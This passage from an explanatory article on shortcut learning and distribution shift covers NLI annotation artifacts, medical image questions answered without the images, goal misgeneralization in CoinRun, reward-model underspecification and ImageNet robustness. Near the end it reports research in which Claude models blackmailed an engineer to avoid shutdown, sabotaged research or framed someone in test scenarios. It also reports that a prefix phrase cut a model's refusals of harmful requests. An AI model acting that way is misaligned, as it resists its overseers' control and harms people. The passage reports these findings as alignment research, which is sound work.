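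A larger comparison the same year, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, covered 20 models and images from 34 medical centers. All 20 models were sensitive to differences between centers, but the degree varied widely. Choosing a less sensitive model and correcting its embeddings afterwards considerably reduced the resulting diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them.

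## Dataset artifacts in language and multimodal models

The people who write a text dataset leave patterns in its sentences, much as hospitals leave marks on their X-rays. The best-documented case is natural language inference, the task where the 100 BERT models differed so much on the HANS test. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the premise may entail or contradict the hypothesis.

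To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely untrue (contradiction). People who write many hypotheses fall into routines. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker can quickly contradict it by writing that she is not taking money for them, or write a neutral sentence by adding a motive, such as providing for her family. These routines leave clues to the label, called annotation artifacts, in the hypothesis itself.

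The instructions given to annotators can also produce artifacts. SNLI's guidelines included an example about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment in the dataset.

### Classifying the hypothesis alone

If the hypothesis contains no clues to the label, a classifier that never sees the premise can do no better than always giving the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested for such clues by training fastText on only the hypotheses from SNLI and MNLI. FastText is a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighboring words in a text. MNLI, the dataset used to fine-tune the BERT models, covers more kinds of writing than SNLI.

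| Test set | Always giving the most common label | Hypothesis-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The classifier lost less than two points on the out-of-distribution text in the last row. Workers had written those hypotheses under the same instructions, so the clues were still present. A shift in subject or style won't expose a shortcut if the spurious feature comes from the way the dataset was made.

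To find the clue words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

This measure is zero when a word is equally common under every label, and positive when the word and the label occur together more often than expected by chance. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" indicated contradiction. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words, counting punctuation marks as words, were neutral.

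Each clue is weak or rare alone. None of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds of contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. If a third of the examples without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of those with it are. The classifier reached 67% on SNLI by combining many such clues.

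Models trained on the dataset can still learn these clues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI was most confident about contradictions, and its main clues were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Replacing the workers with language models doesn't remove the problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI, so language models may share writing patterns that differ from people's.

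### Whether full models used the clues

To test whether clues in the hypothesis affect models that also see the premise, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three of the best inference models of the time. The strongest scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI, the corresponding scores were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%.

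Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The scores are evidence that the models also used other information. The hard examples are the ones the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model using only the same clues would score close to zero on them, and this one got nearly three quarters right. Some hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, such as a subtle relation between the sentences, so the 21-point gap doesn't measure how much the model depended on the clues.

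A more direct test is to edit the sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose tool looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, removed clue words without changing the relation between the sentences, then checked whether the model's answer changed. BERT used clues to contradiction that RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, ignored. The dataset was the same for both, so a developer can't determine which models depend on a correlation just by finding it in the data.

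Deleting the easy examples from the training data can create new artifacts. If we remove every contradiction containing "no", the remaining examples with that word are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to those labels. Deletion can also remove examples that a model should learn from, such as those showing that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clues across labels instead. They point out that the problem is how often each clue appears with each label, not an error in any single example.

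By the early 2020s, researchers had found shortcuts in many language tasks. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reviews this work, mostly on models with fewer than a billion parameters fine-tuned for one task, such as natural language inference or question answering. It identifies shortcut learning as a major reason for these models' low robustness.

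People now mostly prompt general-purpose models with instructions, sometimes adding a few worked examples. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys a growing number of studies that find shortcuts in this setting too. These shortcuts are harder to identify because the training data is vast and often secret, and nobody can run a hypothesis-only test on all of it.

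### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Language models may use the grammar of a question as a shortcut. Training data often pairs a subject area with a few recurring sentence patterns, so a model could guess the kind of answer from the pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has similar grammar but no meaning.

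To test the idea, they built the correlation into a dataset. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to, and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of openly published language models, on 21,606 of these sentences. They then tested the models on prompts reworded in several ways, sometimes using a pattern that belonged to a different subject area. The table gives the share of correct answers from the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

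| Wording of the prompt | Pattern from the same subject area | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same grammar | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The antonym row is the best evidence that the model's answers depended little on meaning, since reversing the sense of the prompt made almost no difference. But accuracy was only 13% for random words with the same grammar, so the model seems to have relied on familiar wording as well as grammar.

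The drop in the right-hand column is also hard to interpret. To avoid giving away the subject area, Shaib and colleagues worded the prompts neutrally, with phrases like "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". A place or person is associated with many things, so the sentence pattern was one of the few clues to which fact the model should supply. Part of the drop may come from prompts that didn't specify one answer. Still, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach models of every size tested, from 1 to 13 billion parameters, to use sentence patterns this way.

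Evidence that existing models do this is weaker. When words in the prompts were replaced with synonyms, GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets with 69% accuracy on patterns classed as familiar and 36% on those classed as unfamiliar. Shaib and colleagues couldn't see its training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it hadn't. A model that gets a prompt wrong will often get it wrong again after a few words change, whatever the reason for the first mistake, so this method would find a gap in almost any model. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative, and they tested no reasoning models.

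They also tested safety training in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, which refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When they put a phrase typical of reasoning exercises before each request, the model refused only 2.5%. They attribute this to the exercises in its training data, none of which called for a refusal. When they replaced the words in the phrase with synonyms but kept its grammatical pattern, the model refused 35.7%, so most of the drop depended on the exact phrase. A phrase typical of math problems raised refusals to 48.1%.

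### Medical questions without the pictures

Researchers run a test similar to the hypothesis-only test on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They remove the image and count how many questions the model still gets right. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research preprint, with quiz questions from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Each question has a short patient description, one or more images and a list of possible answers. The last column covers 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image.

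| Model | JAMA: with image → without | NEJM: with image → without | NEJM, image required: with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

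A sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly with or without images. All six were several generations old by late 2026. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a separate comparison of clinical tools that had already used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

The small drops on JAMA are not in themselves a sign of shortcuts. A good doctor can often make a diagnosis from the patient's history, and the clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged most JAMA questions answerable from the text. But such a benchmark is a poor measure of how well a model reads images.

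The 175 questions that require an image are more revealing. Random guessing among five options would get about 35 right, give or take 5. GPT-5 got 66 right without the images, far more than chance would explain. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often declined to answer without the image, which is a reasonable response when the question requires one.

Gu and colleagues then altered the questions to find out where the correct guesses came from. Reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score without images from 66 correct answers to 56, which they take as evidence that it relied on the position of the answer. This evidence is weak because the drop could also be due to chance. With the images present, reordering raised the score from 116 to 124, an increase they attribute partly to chance.

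Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. As the researchers swapped in one to four wrong options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell steadily from 37.7% to 20%, the rate of random guessing. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because a model that can see the picture can easily rule out irrelevant options. So the original set of options contained the information that helped GPT-5 guess.

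That information could be an artifact of how exams are written. Exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, which can make the right one stand out as the option most like all the others. A model could also have memorized the answers, since many of these questions are public. If the question text is only a request for the diagnosis, the list of options may be all that identifies the question, and replacing the list would stop a model from recalling the answer.

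In the last of these tests, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that supported a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They attribute the drop to reliance on learned pairings of images and answers, but concede that the new images may have been harder to read. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, because a model is marked wrong whether it kept the original answer or misread the new image. Both models still chose the answer the new image supported about half the time, well above chance.

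Newer models in this group were better at using images but also more likely to guess without them. *MIRAGE* (March 2026) found that the problem was still widespread. When an image was missing, models often described one anyway and reasoned from the description. On all six benchmarks it examined, three of them medical, models achieved more than half of their accuracy without the images. Both studies predate the models of late 2026, so they don't show whether the effect has since shrunk.

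### Three causes of a misleading score

A score on these medical questions can mislead because the questions contain artifacts, because they appeared in the model's training data, or because they test the wrong task. Only artifacts lead to shortcuts in the sense used here, which are rules that work on new examples from the same source but fail elsewhere. Memorized answers fail even on new examples from the same source. If the questions test the wrong task, a model may learn that task without shortcuts and still be unable to do the one it is deployed for.

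Two simple experiments can separate these causes. One removes the input a question depends on, and the other has the same people write new questions. The table shows what we would expect if only one cause were present.

| Cause | Published questions, input removed | New questions, complete | New questions, input removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact in the questions | Above chance | Score holds | Above chance |
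| Questions seen in training | Above chance | Score falls | Chance |
| Wrong task | Chance | Score holds | Chance |

Gu and colleagues ran the experiment in the first column, which can't distinguish artifacts from memorization. The experiment in the last column would. The SNLI result doesn't have this ambiguity, because fastText was trained only on hypotheses from the training set and tested on hypotheses it hadn't seen.

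Neither experiment detects a test of the wrong task, because the score would hold up even though the test doesn't measure what matters to users. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) criticizes medical licensing exams for this. Language models now score almost perfectly on them, but clinical work also includes writing notes and explaining things to patients, so MedHELM organizes its tests around such tasks. *Position*, a paper on clinical AI, argues that developers should use benchmarks only to choose which systems to try, because many systems with high accuracy on past records have failed in practice, while some with modest scores have helped patients. Stress tests can have the same defect. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* warns that the data used in robustness tests doesn't always resemble routine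 clinical data.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a general explanation of why exams written for people can be the wrong test for a model. These exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

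They state this formally. Let f be an interpretation of a concept, a function that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct one. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which the following holds for every interpretation a person might have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on all of S but disagrees with it somewhere else. The exam is valid for people but not for such a model. As with any held-out test, a high score still predicts a high score on more questions of the same kind. But to predict from the score how the model will use the concept, we have to assume that it can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people can.

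To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. When asked whether something was an example of a concept, the models were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly classified them as not rhyming.

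These results suggest that asking for a definition is a poor test of whether a model can apply a concept. Definitions of common concepts appear many times in training text, so a model may recall them. The results don't show that the models used a shortcut, because the experiment doesn't identify any feature that led to the correct definitions.

The most important objection in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that Mancoridis and colleagues gave no comparable test to people. Students often memorize a definition and then can't apply it, so the researchers may be wrong to assume that a correct definition proves understanding in people. They do show examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but chosen examples can't replace a human error rate. The post also questions the psychology material, 40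 texts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts labeled the texts, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a short personal story shows a particular bias.

Another objection is that the paper doubles its error rates, so that 1 means no better than guessing. The post halves all the rates to undo this, which gives 20% for producing and editing examples. But the paper doubled only the classification rates, so the correct figure for those two tasks is 40%. The post's author suspects that people would have lower error rates than even the halved ones, so the missing comparison with people weakens the paper's claim about human understanding more than its evidence that the models had a problem.

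Mancoridis and colleagues also tried an automatic method. After a model answered a benchmark question correctly, it wrote new questions on the same concept, answered them, and graded its own answers in a separate session. In one example, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Any such disagreement means that either the answer or the grade is mistaken. Errors that the grading misses go uncounted, so the researchers treat the result as a lower bound. Across nine models, the grade was not the expected one in about 31% of cases. But the method counts a careless slip or a badly posed question as a misunderstanding, so the result is a lower bound on mistakes of all kinds rather than on misunderstandings alone.

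Models trained to reason at length did not do consistently better. When judging examples it had produced itself, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contradicted itself about 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. But on the automatic test, R1's rate of unexpected grades was 25%, compared with 19% for V3. Both models date from around the start of 2025.

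## Reward models and agents that learn the wrong objective

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns from rewards instead of labeled answers. It takes a series of actions, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Developers can test it in environments they kept out of training, just as they test a classifier on held-out photographs. But if two strategies earn the same reward in all of these environments, the score can't show which one the agent has learned.

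### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practice on many different ones. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points.

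The researchers then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still navigated the level competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, going to the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward. The result was consistent across random seeds, which suggests an inductive bias, as the same consistency did for the networks that always relied on the simplest coordinate.

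An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and found that their agents hit the real one more often. This doesn't prove that the agents were partly seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, suggests that its standard agent's 3.63% advantage over a baseline could come entirely from avoiding lava and monsters and not getting stuck.

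Besides "go right", the agent could have learned "go to the wall" instead of "go to the coin". The training method used an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it got there. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different rules, as the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward.

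### A failure of goal, not of ability

The CoinRun agents usually got past the coin and reached the end of the level, so they had the skill to collect it. Agents that had lost their abilities in the new environment would have died or gotten stuck. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the reward. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behavior, so an agent can have one without internally representing what it is trying to achieve.

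They also give a formal test. Let τ be the path an agent takes in the new environment. One probability, p_agt(τ), is how likely that path would be for something that aims at a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The other, p_dev(τ), is how likely it would be for something that follows a fixed rule for acting, averaged over many such rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average over its paths:

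p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, one agent went to where the goal used to be. The negative log probability of its path was 14.1 if the agent was pursuing a goal (−log p_agt) and 30 if it was not (−log p_dev), so the path was about e^15.9, or 8 million, times as likely under the first explanation. For another agent, which got stuck when its starting point moved, the figures were 72 and 69, which favors the explanation without a goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and requires choosing beforehand which goals to consider likely. In CoinRun, the diagnosis is therefore based on watching what the agents do and on follow-up tests such as the passable wall.

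Goal misgeneralization also differs from the failure caused by a badly designed reward, where an agent can score well by doing the wrong thing. In CoinRun the reward was correct throughout, and the agents scored poorly once the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach harmful situations that an incapable one never would.

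### Varying the training levels

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level, including in places where none had appeared during training.

This is a better result than Nagarajan and colleagues got with image classifiers, which often kept using a shortcut when 5% of the training data contradicted it. But CoinRun may be an easy case. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and these agents went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position over a larger region around the corner during training gradually reduced the problem, but the agents kept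 relying on location until the region was quite large.

Designers also need to know what to vary in the training environments. In another maze, the researchers rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake if the designers cared about shape rather than color, but nothing in training distinguished the two.

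A proxy can also be a useful step toward the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a game where they needed a key to open each chest and earned points only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When later levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless.

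### Learning the reward from people

A programmer can easily write a rule that detects when a character touches a coin, but not one that detects a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the usual formula is:

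P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. This ambiguity is harmless when a single reward model ranks the answers to a prompt. A more serious ambiguity is that two reward models that fit the comparisons equally well can rank answers differently when those answers are unlike any that people compared.

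Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model itself to maximize

average reward − λ · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and λ sets how heavily to penalize that movement.

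Both methods cause a distribution shift. The reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons, but now it scores answers that were selected for high scores or produced by a model trained to get them, including any whose high scores are errors. The lender had a similar problem when its applicants all switched to Oxford shoes, but here the training process itself finds features that raise the score without making the answer better.

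### Twenty-five reward models with similar accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models are underspecified. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries faithful to the source. For the last task, the reward models learned from labels on single examples instead of comparisons.

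The largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out data for the Reddit summaries, 69.2% for helpfulness and 91.3% for faithfulness. The standard deviation among the 25 models was at most 1.2 points at every size. But two Reddit models that are each wrong on 28.6% of comparisons could still disagree on as many as 57% of them, even without distribution shift.

The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of n answers and had the other reward models score its picks. The model that did the picking gave them the highest scores, because choosing the maximum favors answers that it overrates. Among the other models, those that shared the picker's pretraining seed scored its picks significantly higher than those that didn't. Pretraining had therefore given models with the same seed some of the same errors, and fine-tuning on the preference data had not removed them. The gap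 remained in the larger models.

For Reddit summaries and helpfulness, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. The two answers may sometimes be nearly equal in quality, so this figure alone doesn't show that either choice was bad.

During RLHF on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the language model every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when λ was low and the language model could move further from its starting point. It was also lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds. A language model trained on one reward model was therefore adapting to features of that reward model that others trained on the same preferences didn't share.

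Combining the scores of five reward models helped, and helped more when the models had different pretraining seeds, but it could not correct errors that all five shared. Training for faithfulness still produced summaries that were too short, training for summary quality produced wordy ones, and training for helpfulness produced formulaic answers. Comparing reward models with different seeds therefore reveals only some of their errors, just as comparing the 100 BERT models would not reveal that they all failed on passives.

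### Alignment training in current language models

Developers can't afford to train the largest language models 25 times. Researchers instead change the alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, and check whether the resulting change in behavior carries over to other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

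Kutasov and colleagues studied a problem that had appeared in Claude 4. In fictional scenarios where a model worked as an agent with a strong goal, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. That training had been enough for models that people mainly used for chatting.

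The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives dataset sizes in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
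| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, all the training examples showed a model declining temptations much like those in the tests, but the rate fell by only a third. Including the reasons for declining worked much better. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples look much less like the tests. They still achieved the same result with 1/28 of the data.

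The models in the last two rows scored about the same on these tests, but on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehavior, the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehavior on held-out audit measures. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can leave the developer worse off, because it removes the misbehavior that would have warned them of a problem without fixing much of the problem itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

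The format of the advice data did little by itself to reduce misbehavior. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior rate was 19%, close to the rate with no further training. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

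Other results suggest that what a model learns can become tied to incidental details of its training. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools that were no use for the task to chat-based training modestly sped up improvement on the tests. As with the coin, varying an irrelevant detail seems to have made the training apply more widely.

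Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment from inside the same company, so it draws on more cases but isn't independent confirmation.

Training to fix a known problem can, however, have effects beyond the benchmark used to develop it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training to fix ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Public benchmarks already measured all ten problems, so it is unclear how well this would work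 for problems nobody has yet described.

Removing bad examples from the training data is often not enough either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied versions of Google's Gemini fine-tuned on answers written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers eliminated blackmail in a test scenario, while dropping the prompts did not. The researchers don't know which properties of the remaining data pass on the behavior.

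### How far the parallel with classifiers goes

A reward model trained on comparisons is a classifier that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. It has a held-out accuracy, and Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the seed between models, so D'Amour and colleagues' definition of underspecification applies unchanged.

Underspecification also applies to CoinRun if we replace accuracy with reward, since several strategies earned the maximum reward in training. The consequences of an agent's error can differ from those of a classifier's error because an agent's actions determine what it encounters next. A classifier that mistakes a cow for a camel still gets the same next photograph, but an agent that runs past the coin reaches a part of the level it would otherwise not have entered.

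The parallel with Kutasov and colleagues' results is only an analogy. Two of their models scored about the same on the test and behaved differently elsewhere, but they were trained on different data, so they didn't come from a single training procedure. The experiments also didn't isolate a feature that the narrowly trained models relied on, as moving the coin did. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about misbehaving AIs. This fallback would play the role that simplicity bias plays in a classifier, but they have tested it only indirectly, by changing the name in the scenario and adding better stories. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which could help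 test such explanations.

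## Whether test scores rank models correctly after a shift

Across many models and many ordinary shifts, the model with the best held-out accuracy is usually also the best one after the shift, and the relation between the two scores can be very regular. Most of the failures in the preceding sections came from tests that researchers designed to expose a particular weakness, and such tests can't be used to estimate how often the ranking holds.

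### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and had online workers check the labels using the original instructions. Models' accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both test sets, and AlexNet, a much older network, ranked 64th on both.

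Each point of accuracy gained on the original test set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new images. If almost a decade of reuse had led researchers to fit their models to the original images, gains on the original test should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new one. Reuse could still have caused an equal loss for all models, but Recht and colleagues think the new images were just a little harder. They assembled three versions of the new test set from one pool of images. All the images had correct labels, and the versions differed only in how often workers had matched an image to its label. Average accuracy across the versions ranged from 12 points below the original test to 2 points above it.

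Knowing how models rank is enough to choose between them, but deciding whether a model's error rate is tolerable requires knowing its accuracy. The original test overstated accuracy by an amount Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity in more than 3,000 models and a much wider range of shifts. They found that OOD accuracy often rises linearly with ID accuracy after a probit transform of both.

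The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ⁻¹(a) is the value below which it falls with probability a. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where gaining one more point means removing a large share of the remaining errors. The line is then:

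Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + v

Two models are enough to draw a line relating accuracy on the new test to accuracy on the original. In the ImageNet data, AlexNet fell from 56.5% on the original test to 44.0% on the new one, and ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. The probit transform converts AlexNet's accuracies to 0.164 and −0.151, and ResNet-152's to 0.782 and 0.440. The line through these two points has a slope u of about 0.96 and an intercept v of about −0.31.

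VGG-19 scored 74.2% on the original test, which transforms to 0.650. The line gives 0.96 × 0.650 − 0.31 = 0.314, and Φ(0.314) is 62.3%. VGG-19's measured accuracy on the new images was 61.9%. For PNASNet, the best network on the original test, the line gives 72.6%, and the network scored 72.2% on the new images. For a method that predates deep networks, the line gives about 25%, and the method scored 24.1%.

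For 219 ImageNet models, Miller and colleagues report that the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy accounts for 99.6% of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy (R² = 0.996). For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984, even though OOD accuracy was measured only in the worst-performing region of the world. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line. Some models pretrained on other data had higher OOD accuracy than the line predicts.

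The fit was looser for images from wildlife cameras at new locations, where R² was 0.881 for pretrained models and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. Beery and colleagues' classifier doubled its error rate under this kind of shift.

A high R² doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of similar models. When R² is 0.996, the typical distance from the line is about 6% of the spread among all the models (√0.004 ≈ 0.063). That is much smaller than the gap between AlexNet and PNASNet, but it can exceed the gap between two leading networks. PNASNet beat NASNet by 0.4 points on the original test, but both scored 72.2% on the new one. The line also can't be used to rank models with equal held-out accuracy, such as the fifty ResNet-50s.

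R² also doesn't show whether the line slopes up or down, and a few outliers can inflate it. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting OOD accuracy, includes a case with a high R² where the predicted and actual accuracies moved in opposite directions. It therefore relies on rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models.

### Why the scores might fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

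accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

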